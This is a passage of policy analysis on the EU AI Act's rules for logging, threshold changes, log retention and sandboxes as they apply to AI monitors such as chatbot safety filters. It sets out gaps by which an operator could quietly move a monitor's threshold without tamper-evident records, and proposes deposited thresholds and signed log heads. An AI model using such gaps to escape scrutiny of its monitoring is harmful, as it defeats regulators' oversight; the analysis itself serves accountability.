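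For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43 also exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its documentation. The FDA's change plans are similar, but the FDA has to approve a plan before the manufacturer can use it. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It could therefore plan a wide range for its threshold, assess that range as acceptable and later move the threshold within it. Market surveillance authorities can investigate and impose penalties, but usually only after the system is in use.

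These articles do not require anyone to hold logs outside the operator's control. Articles 19 and 26 leave the logs with the companies whose conduct they record, and authorities can ask for access. The articles on logging also do not require hash chains, witnesses or any other means of showing that a log is complete. The Act does require high-risk systems to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their behaviour or results, but an operator who edits its own threshold is not an unauthorised third party.

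The six-month minimum is also much shorter than the ten years for which providers must keep their technical documentation. An authority investigating a complaint after a year might therefore find a description of the threshold change but none of the readings it affected, and so could not work out what the verdicts would have been under the old limit. Other laws may require longer retention, and the Act requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose, which gives authorities some room to insist on longer retention.

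These duties also do not cover many of the monitors discussed so far. A general chatbot is not a high-risk system merely because it filters dangerous requests. Developers of large general-purpose models have separate duties, and the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Beyond Training* criticises this threshold because it ignores computing power used at inference, which can make a model more capable without further training. That is a fair criticism of the threshold, but developers of models above it must also assess risks and report serious incidents. Those duties continue while people use the model, but they do not require a record of the limit that a monitor applied on a given day.

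The Act's regulatory sandboxes may be the easiest place to test stricter evidence requirements. Article 57 requires the authority to give participants written proof of their activities and a report on the results, and Duddu and colleagues designed KNOX's signed records with that article in mind. The authority could require companies, as a condition of entry, to deposit their thresholds with it before the trial and send it the signed log heads during the trial. It would then hold the evidence itself, at least until the system left the sandbox.
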